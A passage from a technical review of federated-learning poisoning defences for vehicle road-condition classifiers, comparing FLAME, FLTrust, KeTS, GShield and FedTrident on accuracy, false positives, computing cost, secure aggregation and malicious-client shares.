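| FoolsGold | Similarity of output-layer updates | 76.0% | 35.5% |
| FLTrust | Similarity to an update from the server's clean data | 21.0% | 13.8% |

All four clustering defences did worse on uneven data, even though uneven data made the same attacks less successful against an undefended model. FLTrust did better on uneven data. Like EnCAgg, it has a trusted reference, so it does not rely on identifying which group of clients is honest.

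FoolsGold also had a lower attack success rate on uneven data, which fits its assumption that honest clients differ from one another. But its average accuracy there was only 24.8%, so the lower attack success rate may simply reflect the model's general failure to classify inputs correctly.

On CIFAR-10, uneven data reduced FLAME's accuracy from 76.0% to 68.9% but hardly changed its attack success rate (21.4% on IID data and 20.3% on uneven data). With a geometric median, which uses every client's update, accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 75.0%. FLAME's larger loss is consistent with it discarding honest updates, although the noise it adds could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues note that strict outlier filtering made some defences converge slowly on uneven data, and that these defences needed a lower learning rate.

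The benchmark has no data-poisoning results for DeepSight or FoolsGold on CIFAR-10, because both produced errors with the settings used. It therefore cannot show how they compare on ResNet-18, where examining the output layer should help most.

These averages also mostly reflect backdoor attacks. Across all defences, targeted label flipping had an average success rate of 9.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.2% for BadNets, a standard backdoor attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data, but their conclusion does not cover detectors built specifically for label flipping.

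### Honest outliers flagged as malicious

Gangwal and colleagues argue that defences often mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. They trained models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 100 clients, and selected 80 per round. The defences they compared with KeTS lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, apart from FLTrust, whose accuracy stayed low throughout.

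This fits their argument but does not prove it. They measured accuracy, not the false positive rate, and they say the result could also be due to the attacks being designed to get past existing defences. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations, and it did not include a detector that clusters updates at selected output neurons.

KeTS compares each client only with its own past updates, which is meant to protect honest outliers. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. The score falls when the client's update differs from its previous one in direction or length, and drops to zero if the angle between the two exceeds 90 degrees. The server then groups the scores and keeps the updates from the group with the highest scores.

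Without an attack, accuracy on MNIST was 83.67% with KeTS and 83.77% with plain averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 61.31% and 61.30%, respectively. Testing without an attack is a simple way to look for harm from false positives, although overall accuracy can stay high even when the model stops recognizing a rare class.

Like other history checks, KeTS would miss steady label flipping. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a conventional defence, such as the median, against data poisoning. KeTS may also be less suitable for cars than for simulated clients with fixed datasets, because a car's images change with the seasons. The first snow of winter, for example, could change the direction of an honest update.

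GShield is closer to the neuron-wise detectors because it targets label flipping and uses last-layer gradients. It works in two phases.

1. For the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, it assumes that every client is honest. It measures how similar the clients' last-layer gradients are, splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, and keeps the larger, denser cluster. From this cluster it records the average similarity, μ, and the standard deviation, σ.
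2. In later rounds, it calculates each client's similarity score, s, and discards the update if |s − μ| / σ exceeds a threshold.

After the first phase, GShield no longer has to split the cohort in two, so it can accept every update in a round without an attack. But it bases its standard for normal updates on only one of two honest clusters. If that cluster has an average similarity of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a car with unusual data and a score of 0.60 is four standard deviations below the average. With a threshold of two or three standard deviations, GShield would discard that car's update whenever it scored this low.

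Sameera K. M. and colleagues describe the updates GShield discards as malicious or low-quality, but some could come from an honest car that photographs mostly ice. The researchers measured source recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but not how many honest updates GShield discarded. The strongest direct evidence on honest outliers would be a false positive rate for clients with rare data, but the evaluations of KeTS and GShield don't include one.

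The experiments used 50 clients, with half selected in each round. The next table gives source recall on two image datasets after five attack-free rounds.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, 5% malicious | Fashion-MNIST, 25% malicious | EMNIST digits, 5% malicious | EMNIST digits, 25% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 94.5% | 80.5% | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.3% | 88.8% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
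| Median | 95.0% | 83.5% | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| FLAME | 95.6% | 85.0% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| GShield | 95.9% | 92.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

GShield's lead was small with 5% malicious clients and larger with 25%. It also depended on the length of the attack-free phase. With 25% malicious clients and 15 attack-free rounds, GShield led FLAME by only 0.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, and its recall on EMNIST was 88.4%, almost 10 points lower than with five attack-free rounds. This drop is hard to explain, because a longer attack-free phase should have given GShield a better baseline.

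The experiments also covered two network traffic datasets, but those results are harder to use because some values given for one dataset in the text appear under the other in the results table.

These results support using last-layer gradients against label flipping, but not the density rule in DEFEND and FedTrident, which treats the denser cluster as poisoned. GShield treats the larger, denser cluster as honest, but it uses this rule only when no attackers are present, so the experiments do not test which assumption is correct during an attack. The attack-free phase is also a strong requirement, which would not be met under FedTrident's threat model because malicious clients are present from the start.

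### Why the choice of tester matters

FLAME's performance varies widely between studies. For DeiT-Tiny on the friction task, Liu and Papadimitratos report a global accuracy of 57.54% with FLAME and 77.89% with no defence. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, FLAME was among the best defences against data poisoning. Its average accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data was 68.9%, almost the same as the 69.5% without a defence.

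The tasks and models differ, so this does not prove that FLAME was poorly tuned in the road experiments. But FLAME adds noise, and too much noise can ruin a model that the attack would have damaged only slightly. If that happened in the road experiments, part of DEFEND and FedTrident's lead over FLAME comes from FLAME's settings.

FLTrust's results differ between studies in a similar way. In the benchmark, it averaged about 90% accuracy against model poisoning on uneven MNIST data, the best of all the defences. Gangwal and colleagues found that it did much worse than KeTS, which averaged over 82%. The likely reason is the size of the server's clean dataset, because they found that FLTrust matched KeTS once the dataset had more than 2,000 images, over three times as many as a single client held.

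Even an independent test of the neuron-wise detectors could replace one set of favourable settings with another, unless it tuned every method on data separate from the test data.

### Computing cost and vehicle hardware

Liu and Papadimitratos leave trials in real vehicle networks to future work. They measured the road classifier on the Jetson Orin Nano, where it needed about 17 to 101 megabytes of memory, depending on the model. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 30 centimetres while ResNet-18 classifies one image and 1.5 metres while DenseNet-121 does.

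The measurements do not include training on the car, which needs more memory and time than classifying images. In the friction task, each client has 588 images on average and trains on each one three times per round. If training on an image takes three times as long as classifying it, one round would take about a minute with ResNet-18 and four and a half minutes with DenseNet-121.

The detector runs on the server, so the Jetson measurements don't apply to it. The computation in the neuron-wise step grows in proportion to the number of clients in the cohort and the size of the output layer. With ResNet-18, 1,000 clients and six classes, the server would process about 3 million numbers, compared with 11 billion in the full updates. With 27 classes, it would process about 14 million, which is still little work for a server.

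FedTrident's other steps take more computation than its output-layer step, although Liu and Papadimitratos calculate that the output-layer step dominates. They count each running sum of past updates as a single number, but each sum is as long as the whole model. With 14 accepted ResNet-18 updates, the server performs about 157 million additions per round for these sums, more than 2,000 times the 62,000 numbers in the output-layer step. This is still manageable, since ordinary averaging takes about as much work. Storage is a bigger problem, because sums for a million cars would take up about 43 terabytes.

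Validation takes additional time. ResNet-18 needs about 2 milliseconds per image on the A100, the data-centre processor used in the simulations, so testing 14,550 images one at a time would take the server about 32 seconds.

The closest measurement of how long clustering on the last layer takes comes from GShield, which took 0.12 to 0.36 seconds in tests by Sameera K. M. and colleagues. FLAME took 0.40 to 1.86 seconds.

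Zhang and colleagues advise against detectors that extract and cluster detailed features, because DeepSight, one such detector, needed about 1.7 million times as much computation as simple averaging. Much of that computation comes from steps that neuron-wise detectors don't have, such as running models on up to 20,000 random inputs. The computation required is therefore unlikely to prevent the use of neuron-wise detectors.

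### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

Secure aggregation is a more serious obstacle. This privacy technique gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. In a common version, each pair of clients shares a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

Suppose three clients want to change a parameter by −0.10, −0.10 and +0.40. They agree on the numbers 5, 2 and 7.

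| Client | True change | Random numbers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | +5, +2 | 6.90 |
| B | −0.10 | −5, +7 | 1.90 |
| C | +0.40 | −2, −7 | −8.60 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The server obtains the correct sum, 0.20, but the sum does not show that client C differs from the others. The server also cannot calculate the summed magnitude, 0.60, because positive and negative changes have already cancelled. A neuron-wise detector therefore could not identify the attacked pair, cluster the updates or discard any of them.

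FedTrident sends updates over encrypted connections, which protect them from eavesdroppers but not from the server. Chen and Vikalo showed that an output-layer update reveals information about a client's labels. In the road application, the same information that helps detect attackers could therefore reveal that an honest driver's car has been on snow or ice.

One compromise is to sum updates in small groups and let the server inspect each sum. If 14 honest and six malicious clients were divided at random into five groups of four, only about one group would contain no attacker. Even a perfect detector that discarded the other groups would keep only about four of the 14 honest updates.

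The server could also run the detector in protected hardware that hides the updates from its operator. The detector could then still examine each update individually, but drivers would have to trust the hardware. Neuron-wise detectors have an advantage here because they need to inspect only a small part of each update.

### Ratings need linked updates

Client ratings work only if the server can recognise the same car in different rounds. Liu and Papadimitratos propose pseudonym certificates, which prove that a car is a valid participant without revealing its identity. Each certificate lasts from minutes to hours. Outsiders cannot link one certificate to the next, but the issuing authority can still identify the holder.

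In FedTrident, the server can link a car's updates within one training run but not between runs. This protects drivers' privacy, but it also lets an excluded attacker join the next run with a fresh rating of 0.80 unless the authority revokes the attacker's certificates.

Even within one run, a car's certificate may expire before FedTrident can exclude the car. In the road simulations, FedTrident needs about 15 rounds on average to collect the three flags required for exclusion. If a round takes ten minutes, the server has to link a car's updates for about two and a half hours. If the car receives a new pseudonym after one hour and the server cannot link it to the old one, the car's rating starts again.

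Ratings are even less useful in a large fleet. If the server selected 1,000 cars from 100,000 in each of 60 rounds, only about 2% of the cars would take part three or more times, so FedTrident could exclude at most about 2% of the attackers. It would also rarely subtract past updates, because that step follows exclusion.

For such a fleet, FedTrident's detection-only results would be a better guide than its full-system results, in which average source recall was about 16 points higher. Longer training would give the ratings more time to take effect, but the server would need to link each car's updates for longer.

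### How many clients would be malicious?

The road experiments mostly assume that 30% of clients are malicious, and DEFEND's tests go up to 50%. In 2022, Shejwalkar and co-authors argued that production systems would face far smaller shares. Zhang and colleagues respond that this work leaves the effect of larger malicious groups unclear. In their MNIST test, raising the malicious share from 10% to 48% increased the success of backdoor attacks by 4 to 37 points, while accuracy hardly changed.

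The share of clients that are malicious also affects how useful a detector is. The next table assumes a large fleet, cohorts of 20, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Malicious clients in the fleet | Cohorts with no malicious client | Share of flagged updates that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 5% | 36% | 70% |
| 1% | 82% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99% |

With 1% malicious clients, most rounds contain no attack and more than nine out of ten flagged updates are honest. DEFEND and FedTrident would probably do worse because they always split updates into two clusters.

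Inferring the attacked pair also becomes harder. In one example, ten of 1,000 clients are attackers, and each moves the attacked pair twice as far as an honest client does. An unattacked neuron then ranks above the pair if honest clients move it just over 1% farther than they move the pair. But such an attack would usually do little damage, because each attacker would have to move a parameter more than 99 times as far as an honest client to outweigh the 990 honest clients and reverse the parameter's direction.

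Rare classes are an exception. Suppose only 20 of the 990 honest cars have images of standing water, while all ten attackers have collected such images and relabelled them as dry. The attackers are only 1% of the cohort, but if each car with water images has the same number of them, a third of all water images are mislabelled.

The share of malicious cars may also change suddenly. Liu and Papadimitratos include cars taken over by malware in their threat model, and cars of the same make often run the same software. A single security flaw could therefore turn much of a fleet malicious at once, even if almost every car had been honest until then.
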